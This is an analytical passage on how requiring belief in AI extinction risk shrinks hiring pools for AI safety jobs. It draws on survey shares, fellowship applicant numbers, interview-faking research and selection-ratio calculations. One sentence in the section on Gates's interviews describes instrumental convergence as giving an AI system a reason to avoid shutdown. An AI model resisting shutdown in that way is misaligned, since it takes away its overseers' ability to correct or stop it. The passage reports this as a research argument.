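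Until someone surveys these engineers properly, an employer can only calculate how much the missing figure matters. Suppose that 40% of its qualified pool works at frontier companies and that 51% of the rest would pass at a 10% threshold. The share of the whole pool that would pass could then be anywhere from 31%, if none of the frontier engineers would pass, to 71%, if all of them would. Researchers could narrow this range a great deal by drawing names at random from technical staff at each company, asking ESPAI's basic question and guaranteeing anonymity. With 400 answers, the sampling error would be about 5 points, though researchers would also have to persuade busy, well-paid people to reply.

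## From shares of a profession to numbers of applicants

A requirement that excludes three quarters of a profession can still leave thousands of people. If all 19,874 people invited to the 2024 ESPAI held the same mix of views as the respondents, about 10,100 would pass at a 10% threshold (19,874 × 0.51) and about 5,200 at 25% (19,874 × 0.26). But an employer hires from the much smaller group who could do a particular job and would consider taking it. Most applicants may already hold the belief, so the requirement could exclude a far smaller share of applicants than of survey respondents.

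### From thousands of authors to a few candidates

Those headcounts hold only if everyone invited was eligible and non-respondents think like respondents. If 15,300 authors were eligible, as estimated earlier, about 7,800 would pass a 10% threshold and 4,000 a 25% threshold. Applying the earlier range of 38% to 63%, which allows for non-response, the 7,800 could be between 5,800 and 9,600.

A broader definition of "AI researcher" gives much larger numbers. The UCL survey went to 99,516 AI preprint authors, and applying ESPAI's 51% to that group gives about 50,800 people. But many of those authors were never in ESPAI's sample, so the smaller list is a safer starting point.

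The next table narrows the 15,300 to the candidates for one imaginary job, a research engineer on an alignment team in a particular city. No survey gives these shares, so the ranges are guesses. Each range is a share of the people left after the row above.

| What the job needs | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Enough technical skill | 10% | 40% |
| A specialism close enough to be useful within months | 25% | 75% |
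| Ability to work in that city | 30% | 70% |
| Willingness to accept the pay | 30% | 80% |
| Willingness to change jobs this year | 5% | 20% |

Multiplying all five low guesses leaves 2 people, and multiplying all five high ones leaves about 510, but the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Multiplying the middle of each range (the square root of low × high) gives about 30 people, with a reasonable range of about 8 to 110 if the errors are unrelated. Of those 30, about 15 would pass at a 10% threshold and 8 at 25%.

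The last two rows depend heavily on the employer. A company that pays $400,000 could be near the top of the pay range, and a small charity could be near the bottom. Contracts can also keep a willing person from changing jobs. Fortune (2025) reports that Google DeepMind holds some researchers to clauses that bar them from joining rival firms for six to twelve months. Those researchers might have to wait before joining another company's safety team, but perhaps not before joining a non-profit.

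The calculation also treats belief as unrelated to everything else. Someone who sees a serious chance of extinction may accept lower pay or move to another country for a safety job, so more than 8 of the 30 may pass at 25%.

### The size of the AI safety workforce

One range quoted in 2026 for the number of people working on existential risks from AI is 1,100 to a few thousand. The lower figure comes from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The upper figure matches an estimate in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. That estimate covers people focused on "the most important challenges from AI", which include the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power.

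McAleese searched for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many staff each had. This method misses university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a group with that label, which McAleese accepted when a commenter pointed it out. It also includes some people who work on other things. A staff member at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

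The largest error may be in the count for frontier companies. The technical list gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, a total of 85. Olson (2026) published what she called a rough estimate of the leading companies' safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* in March 2026. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, gives a total of 373 at those three companies and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI. Replacing the 85 with 373 raises the technical workforce to about 900. Some of the gap may be due to hiring between the two counts or a looser definition of safety work, so 600 to 900 is a fair range.

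The comparison with published authors should use this technical range, because the 1,100 includes policy staff and campaigners. The 7,800 authors who would pass at 10% are about 9 to 13 times the technical workforce, and the 4,000 who would pass at 25% are about 4 to 7 times. Some people belong to both groups. Even at the higher threshold, a belief requirement alone would therefore leave plenty of published researchers for a field of this size.

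Vacancies would be a better measure of demand than existing jobs, but they are harder to count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, so a company's total vacancies are a poor guide to how many safety researchers it wants.

The field's growth gives a rough substitute for applicant numbers. In McAleese's model, the technical workforce grows by 21% a year, or about 130 to 190 people, not counting replacements for those who leave. If all the extra people had to be published authors who meet the belief requirement, and 25% of published authors meet it, the field would need to recruit 3% to 5% of that group every year. That is plausible only if an unusually large share of them want to move into safety.

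### How self-selection changes the pass share

People who worry about AI are probably more likely to apply for safety jobs. Let *s* be the pass share in the qualified pool, and let *k* be how many times likelier people who would pass are to apply than people who would fail. Then:

applicant pass share = *ks* ÷ (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

Of 1,000 qualified people, 260 would pass a 25% threshold and 740 would fail. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second apply, so that *k* is 10, the employer gets 26 applications from people who pass and about 7 from people who don't. The rule then removes 22% of applicants, compared with 74% of all qualified people.

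| Value of *k* | Applicants who pass at 10% | Removed at 10% | Applicants who pass at 25% | Removed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% | 26% | 74% |
| 3 | 76% | 24% | 51% | 49% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 78% | 22% |
| 30 | 97% | 3% | 91% | 9% |

With no self-selection, raising the threshold from 10% to 25% removes another 25 of every 100 applicants, compared with about 13 at *k* = 10. But *k* may be lower at the 25% threshold, even for the same job, because people who give extinction a 15% chance count as failing there, and they may be almost as keen to apply as those who pass.

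There is some evidence that self-selection happens, but not of how strong it is. Fortune says that Anthropic's commitment to safety seems to have attracted some top engineers. Its example is Jan Leike, who moved there in 2024 after criticising OpenAI for putting "shiny products" first. We can't tell from one prominent move whether *k* is 2 or 20.

An employer could estimate its own *k* by asking applicants for an extinction-risk estimate in an anonymous survey that plays no part in hiring. If *a* is the share of applicants who pass, then:

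*k* = [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*]

If 85% of applicants gave at least 25%, *k* would be about 16. This result is only as accurate as the figure for *s*, and ESPAI's 26% may be wrong for a pool of engineers who don't publish.

### People who never apply

The requirement can shrink the pool a lot even if few applicants are rejected, because some people won't apply if they know about it. Many could easily find out. Google DeepMind's safety team lists mission alignment first among the qualities it wants. MATS, a fellowship that trains people in AI safety research, tells prospective applicants that it wants people who are "genuinely committed" to the work.

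Suppose the employer with 1,000 qualified people doesn't mention belief at first, and 63 people apply, 26 who would pass at 25% and 37 who would fail. (All the application numbers here are invented.) When it announces the requirement, most of those who would fail stay away, leaving 7. A few who would pass also stay away, perhaps because they think the employer wants certainty or because they dislike having to profess a belief, which leaves 21. The requirement has reduced the number of possible candidates from 63 to 21, a loss of two thirds. But the employer may conclude that it lost only a quarter, because it rejected 7 of 28 applicants for their beliefs.

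The announcement also raised *k* from 2 to 8. The requirement itself can therefore produce a high *k*, so an employer that cites a high *k* as proof that the rule does little harm may be mistaking an effect of the rule for evidence in its favor.

Long hiring processes may have a similar effect. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small AI safety team. People with little interest in the cause have less reason to put up with such a process. Some in the field defend these obstacles because they select for commitment, but they also favor people with savings and free time.

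Some of the people who stay away would have failed the skills test or turned down an offer, so their absence doesn't reduce the number of hires. A clear statement saves them from applying needlessly, and may also encourage people who share the belief to apply. An employer could measure the net effect by randomly sending qualified researchers one of two advertisements, identical except for the sentence about belief, and comparing how many people in each group apply and how well they do on the skills test.

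### Recruiting outside the usual circles

Self-selection is strongest when an employer advertises mainly to people already worried about AI. Advertising at a general machine learning conference, or writing directly to people with impressive work, should lower *k*, so that the requirement excludes a larger share of applicants.

This example again uses invented response rates, this time to compare two ways of reaching the same 1,000 people. An advertisement on an AI safety forum attracts 6% of those who would pass a requirement set at 25% and 0.2% of those who would fail it. Personal approaches with a generous salary attract 20% of those who would pass and 10% of those who would fail.

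| Method | *k* | Interested people who pass | Interested people who fail | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum advertisement | 30 | About 16 | 1 or 2 | 9% |
| Direct approaches | 2 | 52 | 74 | 59% |

Direct recruitment more than triples the number of eligible candidates, although the employer rejects a larger share of applicants. Dropping the requirement would add 74 candidates with direct recruitment, compared with one or two with the forum advertisement. An employer that plans to recruit more widely therefore can't use its past rejection rate to predict how many candidates the requirement will exclude.

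### How many people apply

The best recent applicant numbers come from fellowships. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, including researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* tracks applicants to its summer 2026 programme.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
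| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one mentor group ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The analysis is unsigned and on a separate website, but its number of offers is consistent with the 120 places that MATS's *Summer 2026* lists. On the empirical track, which is the closest to ordinary machine learning research, 107 of 1,683 applicants (6.4%) received offers. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications rose from 1,296 for the previous cohort to 2,210 for this one, a count that includes a few duplicates.

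Other fellowships are at least as selective. Pivotal, which runs a similar programme, says it typically accepts around 3% of applicants and puts the range for comparable programmes at 1% to 5%. These rates can't be used to count how many people apply overall, because the same person may apply to several programmes. Many applicants also fall outside ESPAI's population. For example, Anthropic asks fellowship applicants mainly for strong Python skills and an interest in reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and USC Viterbi (2026) tells students they can apply without a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers.

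Employers also report large numbers of applicants. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job, and one hiring manager regularly finds at least 20 people per round who look ready to advance. Neither figure is specific to machine learning jobs. Some employers also complain of applications that AI has written, or has tailored so heavily that they are not believable.

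### Is belief what limits hiring?

A shortage of people who worry about AI doesn't seem to be the main limit on filling entry-level places. Even if MATS's 2,203 applicants were no more worried than ESPAI's respondents, about 570 would pass at 25%, more than four for each offer. MATS made its largest cut, of 1,187 people, using a score based mainly on research and technical skills.

A belief requirement could still leave MATS with too few applicants after it had selected for skill. Mentors ranked 189 applicants and MATS made 126 offers, so two thirds of those ranked would have to pass for MATS to make as many offers. If belief had no effect on ranking, this would require a *k* of about 1.9 at a 10% threshold and 5.7 at 25%. At the 25% threshold, about 97 would pass with a *k* of 3, which is too few, and about 147 with a *k* of 10, which is enough. Whether the 25% requirement would limit MATS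 therefore depends on the strength of self-selection, which nobody has measured.

MATS also tested something close to a belief requirement. It asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored how well each ranking matched a reference order, as MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains. The score measures agreement about priorities, not how likely applicants think extinction is. MATS then used AUC to check whether the score predicted which applicants mentors would rank. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant they didn't rank, so guessing gives 0.5.

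MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that, among applicants in the final stage, the agreement score had an AUC of about 0.61, compared with 0.68 for the skills score. The skills score had a higher AUC among all applicants (0.82), but that comparison is unfair because MATS used the score to decide who reached the final stage. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the agreement score to the skills score raised the AUC by only 0.028 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.062). Agreement about risks therefore added little to what MATS could predict from skill. If most applicants already agreed, however, the score had little disagreement to detect.

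The number of places is another limit. MATS put 63 ranked applicants on a waiting list in 2026. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and MATS ran the programme with 57, according to its *Summer 2025*.

The shortage is more serious for experienced staff. The research leads that hiring managers described to BlueDot are recognised experts who can choose a question and a method, see the project through to publication and draw on a strong professional network. A fellowship lasting a few months can't produce many people like that, however many students apply.

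At this level, a belief requirement can matter because the starting number is small. Suppose 50 people in the world could lead a particular research team and 5 of them would move this year. If those 5 were no more worried than ESPAI's respondents, and 25% of respondents would pass, only one or two of the 5 would meet the requirement. If worried people were ten times as likely as others to move, about four would. The employer might also lose any of them over pay or location.

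Some AI safety organisations receive hundreds of applications and still leave posts open for months, and some would rather keep a job unfilled than risk a bad hire. Relaxing a belief requirement wouldn't help much if the employer has too little time, or too little confidence in its tests, to choose among the applicants who already meet it.

An employer could find out which limit applies by testing skill first and belief last, then counting the applicants who fail only on belief. If there are none, the requirement isn't ruling out any skilled applicants, although it may still be keeping others from applying. If there are several and the job stays open, the requirement is contributing to the shortage.

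## Misjudged candidates and changing beliefs

The estimates so far of the share of researchers who would pass assume that an employer can tell who holds the required belief and that nobody's belief changes. But interviewers misjudge some candidates, and some researchers change their minds when they hear the arguments. Both can make the pool larger than the surveys suggest, but only a change of mind adds people who meet the requirement.

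### Two kinds of error

An employer screening for belief in AI risk can reject a candidate who holds it (a false rejection), perhaps because the candidate hedges or explains the danger in unfamiliar terms. The employer can also accept a candidate who doesn't hold it (a false acceptance), usually because the candidate gives the expected answers.

Suppose an employer interviews 1,000 people with the same views as the 2024 ESPAI respondents, so that 260 of them put the risk of extinction at 25% or higher. The interviewers accept 90% of those 260 and 20% of the other 740. These rates are illustrative, since no study supplies them. The 382 people who pass, 38% of all candidates, include 234 who hold the belief and 148 who don't, so only 61% of those who pass hold it.

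In general, if *s* is the share who hold the belief, *a* the share of believers whom interviewers accept and *f* the share of everyone else whom they accept:

- share who pass the interview = (*s* × *a*) + ((1 − *s*) × *f*)
- share of those who pass who hold the belief = (*s* × *a*) ÷ (share who pass the interview)

The errors make the pool larger than the 26% who qualify, but they also make the requirement much less effective. Perfect interviewers would turn away 740 people, and everyone left would hold the belief. These interviewers turn away 618, including 26 believers, and raise the share of believers from 26% to 61%. The employer loses 84% as many candidates as it would with perfect interviewers, but the share of believers rises less than half as much.

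The same error rates do less damage when more candidates hold the belief. The last row of the table uses the earlier example, in which people who would pass are ten times more likely to apply.

| Who the employer interviews | Hold the belief | Pass the interview | Believers among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like ESPAI's respondents, 50% threshold | About 14% | 30% | 42% |
| People like ESPAI's respondents, 25% threshold | 26% | 38% | 61% |
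| People like ESPAI's respondents, 10% threshold | 51% | 56% | 82% |
| Self-selected applicants, 25% threshold | 78% | 75% | 94% |

With these error rates, the interview overstates the number of believers whenever fewer than two thirds of candidates hold the belief. An employer that starts recruiting outside the usual circles could therefore end up with many more staff who don't share its view, even with the same interviewers and questions.

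Reducing false acceptances helps most. If the interviewers accepted 10% of non-believers instead of 20%, the share of believers among those who pass would rise from 61% to 76%. If they instead accepted every believer, it would rise only to 64%.

A second interview may not help, because someone who has prepared a convincing answer can give it again. If all 148 non-believers passed again while the second interviewer rejected another tenth of the believers, the share of believers among those who passed would fall to 59%. If instead both interviews had the same error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, 88% of those who passed both would hold the belief.

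### Answers given to win a job

AI Impacts told the people it invited to take its survey that it would anonymise the results, and respondents gained nothing by choosing one probability over another. A job candidate might gain a salary of several hundred thousand dollars by giving the answer the employer wants. The employer may even have published that answer, as Google DeepMind's safety team has done by describing its members' beliefs.

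Candidates could also understate their views. Someone who privately gives extinction a 70% chance may say 30% to avoid sounding extreme. They would still pass a 25% threshold, but could be wrongly rejected at 50%.

Research on personality tests gives some idea of how far people adjust their answers to get a job. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) The pattern was different for certain jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the traits they think the job needs.

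Applicants might really be more conscientious than other people, so that comparison alone doesn't prove faking. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* avoids this problem by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. The participants gave moderately more desirable answers as applicants.

We can turn these gaps into a rough false acceptance rate by assuming that strength of belief follows a bell curve and that 26% of people would pass in an anonymous survey. If wanting the job shifted everyone's answers up by 0.45 standard deviations, 42% would pass, and the employer would accept about 22% of non-believers. With a shift of 0.11, 30% would pass and the false acceptance rate would be about 5%. The 20% in the worked example is therefore plausible, but near the top of this range.

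A belief about AI differs from a personality trait, so the real rate could be higher or lower. Candidates can work out which answer a safety employer wants more easily than which personality it wants. But an interview allows follow-up questions, which a written test doesn't. A candidate who has memorised "25%" may struggle to explain how they got the number or what would lower it.

Answers given under pressure also seem less informative. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues compared how strongly personality test scores correlate with the outcomes they are supposed to predict. The correlation was 0.17 when the stakes were low and 0.13 when they were high. The gap was wider in matched studies, 0.27 versus about 0.12.

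Insincere answers are also a problem for an employer that values honesty. In the worked example, the interviewers reject 592 non-believers and accept 148. If the 148 got through by saying what the interviewers wanted to hear, the requirement has favoured the less candid sceptics over the frank ones. An employer could check for this by surveying new staff anonymously soon after they start. If many gave estimates below the threshold, either the interviewers misjudged them or they have since changed their minds.

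### Does thinking about AI risk make people more worried?

Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of it. This doesn't show that an employer could persuade sceptics by getting them to think about the subject, because the same link could appear even if thinking never changed anyone's mind.

Suppose 260 of 1,000 researchers are worried from the start, and half of them go on to think about the subject a lot, compared with a fifth of the others (both invented figures). That gives 130 worried and 148 unworried people who have thought about it a lot, so 47% of this group is worried, compared with 18% of the 722 who have thought about it little. Nobody in this example changed their mind, but the worried researchers had more reason to keep reading, while many of the others lost interest.

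Some other factor could also lead people both to think about the risk and to worry about it. For example, a doctoral student whose supervisor works on alignment will probably hear more about the risk, and may adopt the supervisor's opinion out of trust. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record people's estimates of the risk, present the arguments to a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone again months later. The two studies below follow people over time, but neither has a comparison group that didn't hear the arguments.

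### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers 11 of the interviews, adds that Gates emailed people without an introduction and paid them to take part.

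Gates asked interviewees whether they accepted two arguments for concern, one about the alignment problem and one about instrumental convergence, which gives an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown. More than half of those who responded to each argument accepted it at some point in the conversation (55 of 95 for alignment and 55 of 91 for instrumental convergence).

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work (Gates 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*).

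That is a large effect for an hour's conversation, but we can't read the 51% as the share persuaded. A "lasting effect" could mean moving from 1% to 3%, which wouldn't meet any threshold considered here, or even becoming more sceptical. Some of the 42 had presumably accepted the arguments already. All 42 were also replying to their interviewer, so some may have been polite. And since the interviews took place before ChatGPT, today's researchers may have heard the arguments already and be less likely to change their minds.

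Far fewer people wanted to work on the problem. Gates asked 55 people in the sample about alignment research. Three already did it and 13 were interested, though almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. The 13 are 24% of those Gates asked, but that overstates interest in the whole sample, because Gates tended not to raise the subject with people who rejected the arguments. If nobody else was interested, the 13 would be 13% of the whole sample.

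Accepting the arguments hardly predicted interest in the work. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, about 32% of those who accepted the alignment argument were interested in working on alignment or already doing so, compared with 31% of those who didn't. Gates's choice of whom to ask may hide a real difference. Still, these results give an employer little reason to predict whether people will want the job from whether it has persuaded them. Gates concluded that researchers mostly wanted to know whether there were alignment projects close to their existing skills and interests.

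Changes in belief were also hard to predict. Gates found that neither sympathy for the arguments nor a researcher's forecast for advanced AI predicted a lasting effect. The best predictor was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind about anything, which correlated at 0.49 with later reporting a lasting effect. That answer would mean less in a job interview, where candidates have a reason to seem open-minded.

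### An evening at Harvard

Participants in the 2026 Harvard study gave probabilities, so the study comes closer to measuring how many people cross a threshold. On 11 March, Nate Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

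According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The share giving at least 40% rose from 57% to 65%, or from about 51 people to 58. The net gain of 7 is 18% of the roughly 38 people who had been below 40%. This is the closest figure to a measured persuasion rate, but it applies to a 40% threshold, and the study doesn't report the same calculation for 10% or 25%.

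Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. If machine learning researchers react more like the experts, an employer should expect to persuade fewer of them, but ten people are too few to settle this.

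The biggest problem with applying these results to hiring is that the audience was self-selected, with a median estimate already about 50%. Only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. They were also asked to assume that AI development would go largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates. They answered again straight after the event, when some may have felt pressure to agree, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Soares also co-wrote the study, so he was helping to measure the effect of his own talk.

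### When to apply the requirement

An employer could require belief at application, or it could require only a willingness to examine the arguments and settle the question of belief after some months. The later decision would add people who start out unconvinced and change their minds:

added pool = (1 − *s*) × share later persuaded

The share later persuaded has to count everyone who would have failed at application, including those who refuse to look at the arguments. If 26% pass at first and 20% of the rest change their minds, the added pool is 0.74 × 0.20, or about 15% of the whole group. The total rises from 26% to 41%. The persuasion rates in this table are assumptions:

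| Share later persuaded | Total who pass at a 10% threshold | Total who pass at a 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 26% |
| 5% | 53% | 30% |
| 20% | 61% | 41% |
| 50% | 76% | 63% |

The 20% row is close to the Harvard result. The 50% row is probably far too optimistic, because it would require roughly every lasting effect in Gates's interviews to be a conversion. The totals also assume that no believer becomes a sceptic. If a tenth of the original 26% did, the total would fall by about 3 points.

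An employer that eventually requires belief will have to dismiss many people if it hires them first and waits for them to come round. Out of 100 people hired without regard to belief from a group like ESPAI's respondents, 26 would pass a 25% threshold from the start and about 15 would come round, leaving 59 to dismiss. If 78 of the 100 already held the belief because of self-selection, about 4 would come round and 18 would have to leave. The delay therefore adds the most people in the groups where it also causes the most dismissals. A fellowship or short contract avoids some of these dismissals because it ends after a few months anyway.

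A delayed test may also produce more insincere answers. Someone who has moved to another city for a job has even more to lose than an applicant by admitting doubt, and has spent months learning how colleagues talk about AI risk. Managers would have more time to notice insincerity, but they might mistake fitting in for conviction.

An employer can avoid that pressure by discussing a reading list with candidates, as suggested earlier, without making the job depend on what they conclude. Sceptics could then answer honestly. Anyone willing and able to take part would join the pool immediately, including people who are never persuaded, so the gain would probably be much larger than (1 − *s*) times the persuasion rate. This would suit an employer that needs its staff to understand the danger, but not one that relies on their belief in the risk to keep them when a competitor offers higher pay.

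## What a smaller pool costs in the quality of hires

If a belief requirement removes half of an employer's candidates, the people it hires will be less skilled on average, but usually by much less than half. An employer that hires only a few of its candidates would have rejected most of the excluded ones anyway. It loses the few it would have hired, and the eligible candidates who replace them may be nearly as good. The drop in quality is much larger for jobs that only a handful of people can do, and in work where a few people produce most of the value.

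### Hiring the best of those who remain

The selection ratio is the number of people an employer hires divided by the number of eligible candidates. An employer that hires 50 people from 1,000 has a selection ratio of 5%. If only the 51% who pass at a 10% threshold in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) are eligible, the pool shrinks to 510 and the ratio rises to 9.8%. At a 25% threshold, 260 are eligible and the ratio rises to 19%.

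To turn these ratios into a loss of skill, assume that skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), that belief has nothing to do with skill, and that the employer ranks everyone correctly and hires from the top. Skill here means the number of standard deviations above the average candidate. Then:

average skill of hires = height of the normal curve at the cut-off ÷ selection ratio

The formula comes from adding up the skill of everyone above the cut-off. The curve's height at *x* is *f*(*x*) = e^(−*x*²/2) ÷ √(2π), and its slope is −*x* × *f*(*x*), so the sum of *x* × *f*(*x*) from a cut-off *z* upwards is *f*(*z*). Dividing *f*(*z*) by the share of candidates above *z* gives their average skill.

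With a selection ratio of 5%, the cut-off is 1.645 and the curve's height there is 0.103, so the average hire is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean (0.103 ÷ 0.05). Someone at that level is better than about 98% of candidates. The average falls to 1.76 (better than about 96%) if 510 candidates remain and to 1.42 (better than about 92%) if 260 remain. Losing 49% of the pool therefore reduces the employer's advantage from choosing the best by 14%, and losing 74% reduces it by 31%.

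The loss is small because the employer only has to go a little further down its list. Without the requirement, it hires the top 50. If 510 candidates are eligible, it hires those who believe in AI risk from roughly the top 98. About 25 of the original 50 still get jobs, and the other 25 jobs go to people ranked 51st to 98th.

If worried people are ten times likelier to apply, 778 of 1,000 applicants pass in the 25% case, and the average hire is 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. The requirement lowers that average by only about 0.1 standard deviations. This comparison assumes that 1,000 people apply with or without the requirement, so it leaves out anyone the requirement discourages from applying.

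The number of hires also matters. The table shows the average skill of hires for three different numbers of hires. For a single hire, this is the expected skill of the best person in a pool of the given size.

| People hired | No requirement (1,000 eligible) | 778 eligible | 510 eligible | 260 eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 3.04 | 2.83 |
| 50 | 2.06 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| 200 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

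At the 25% threshold, an employer that needs 200 people from this pool loses a full standard deviation in hire quality, because it has to hire most of the believers, including many of ordinary ability. An employer hiring one person loses about 0.4 standard deviations. At the 10% threshold, there is a 51% chance that the best candidate in the whole pool passes, in which case an employer hiring one person loses nothing.

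### When the employer can't measure skill well

No employer ranks candidates perfectly, so we multiply the average skill of hires by the validity of the selection test, which is the correlation between test scores and later job performance. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes validity as a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the test predicts performance. O'Reilly's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score* lists the same three inputs: validity, selection ratio and the height of the curve at the cut-off.

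At a validity of 0.5, the figures halve. The average hire is at 1.03 with no requirement, 0.88 if 510 remain and 0.71 if 260 remain, so the losses are 0.15 and 0.32 instead of 0.30 and 0.64. The requirement lowers the quality of hires more when the tests are better. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, a review of hiring research, reports a validity of 0.63 for one combination of methods, which would put the losses at 0.19 and 0.40. An employer that chose at random among eligible candidates would lose no skill by excluding most of them.

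Counts of satisfactory hires may be easier to picture than standard deviations. Taylor and Russell (1939) gave an example in which half of an employer's present staff are satisfactory and its test has a validity of 0.5. If half of our 1,000 candidates would do the job satisfactorily, the same model predicts about 44 satisfactory hires out of 50 with no requirement, 42 with 510 eligible candidates and 39 with 260. The stricter threshold adds about five unsatisfactory hires in 50. This measure ignores differences among satisfactory people, so it is a poor guide to jobs where an outstanding person is worth far more than a good one.

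### Jobs that only 20 people can do

Suppose only 20 people are qualified for a post and all of them would take it. The best of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the group's mean. If only 10 remain, the best is on average 1.54 above that mean, and if only 5 remain, 1.16. These losses of 0.33 and 0.70 are about 1.7 times those for one hire from a pool of 1,000 cut by the same proportions, because the second- and third-best people in a small group tend to be further behind the best.

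A more serious risk is that nobody suitable is left. If *m* people are both good enough and willing, and each has a chance *s* of passing, then:

chance that the post stays empty = (1 − *s*)^*m*

| People good enough and willing | Chance of no eligible candidate at 10% | Chance at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Almost none | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3% | 22% |
| 2 | 24% | 55% |

The number of qualified people therefore matters less than the number who would also move. If only 2 of the 20 would change jobs this year, and each had a 25% chance of meeting the belief requirement, the employer would more likely than not find nobody. Self-selection helps a great deal, because if it raised each person's chance to 78%, the post would stay empty only about 5% of the time.

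Large recruitment rounds face the same limit. To hire 50 believers from a group like ESPAI's respondents, an employer needs about 98 acceptable candidates at the 10% threshold (50 ÷ 0.51) and about 192 at the 25% threshold (50 ÷ 0.26). If it has fewer, it must leave posts open, hire weaker candidates or relax the requirement.

### When a few people do most of the valuable work

Under a normal curve, people far above the average are extremely rare. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) studied 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that individual performance instead follows a power law, in which most people are below the average and a few are very far above it. In *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations*, Aguinis and O'Boyle (2014) attribute the emergence of these "stars" to changes in the nature of work.

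Critics of this research accept that the data don't fit a normal curve, but they see little evidence that a power law fits better than other lopsided distributions. The data on researchers count publications, which depend on more than skill. A professor with a large laboratory and a famous name may publish far more than an equally able colleague without them, and would not necessarily take that advantage to a new employer.

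A power law still gives a useful idea of how bad the loss could be. In this distribution, the share of people whose output exceeds *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), where a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. The average output of everyone above a cut-off is a fixed multiple of the cut-off, and the cut-off for the top share *q* is proportional to *q*^(−1/*a*). A requirement that leaves a share *s* of candidates raises the selection ratio from *q* to *q* ÷ *s*, so:

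share of hires' average output that remains = *s*^(1/*a*)

With *a* = 2, the top fifth of people produce 45% of the output. With *a* = 1.16, they produce 80%, and the top 1% produce more than half. The table compares these two cases with the normal curve. To express losses under the normal curve as percentages, it uses an invented figure of 40% of an average candidate's output for each standard deviation of skill.

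| Eligible, out of 1,000 | Output lost, normal curve | Output lost, top fifth produce 45% | Output lost, top fifth produce 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 778 | 2% | 12% | 19% |
| 510 | 7% | 29% | 44% |
| 260 | 14% | 49% | 69% |

In the most extreme case, losing half the pool means losing almost half the talent. But these figures are averages over very different outcomes. At a 10% threshold, an employer making one hire still has a 51% chance of getting the best person, and otherwise may lose most of the value of the post. The figures also depend on the employer being able to recognise exceptional people before it hires them. If it can't, it would have missed many of them anyway, so the requirement reduces the quality of its hires by less.

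The right model depends on the job. The normal curve seems reasonable for an engineer who keeps training runs going as part of a team, because one person's contribution is limited and colleagues can cover for each other. A heavy tail is more plausible for someone who chooses a research direction, since one good idea can be worth more than years of competent work on a bad one. For a specialist post with a few known candidates, an employer would learn more from listing them than from either curve.

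### Are believers more or less skilled?

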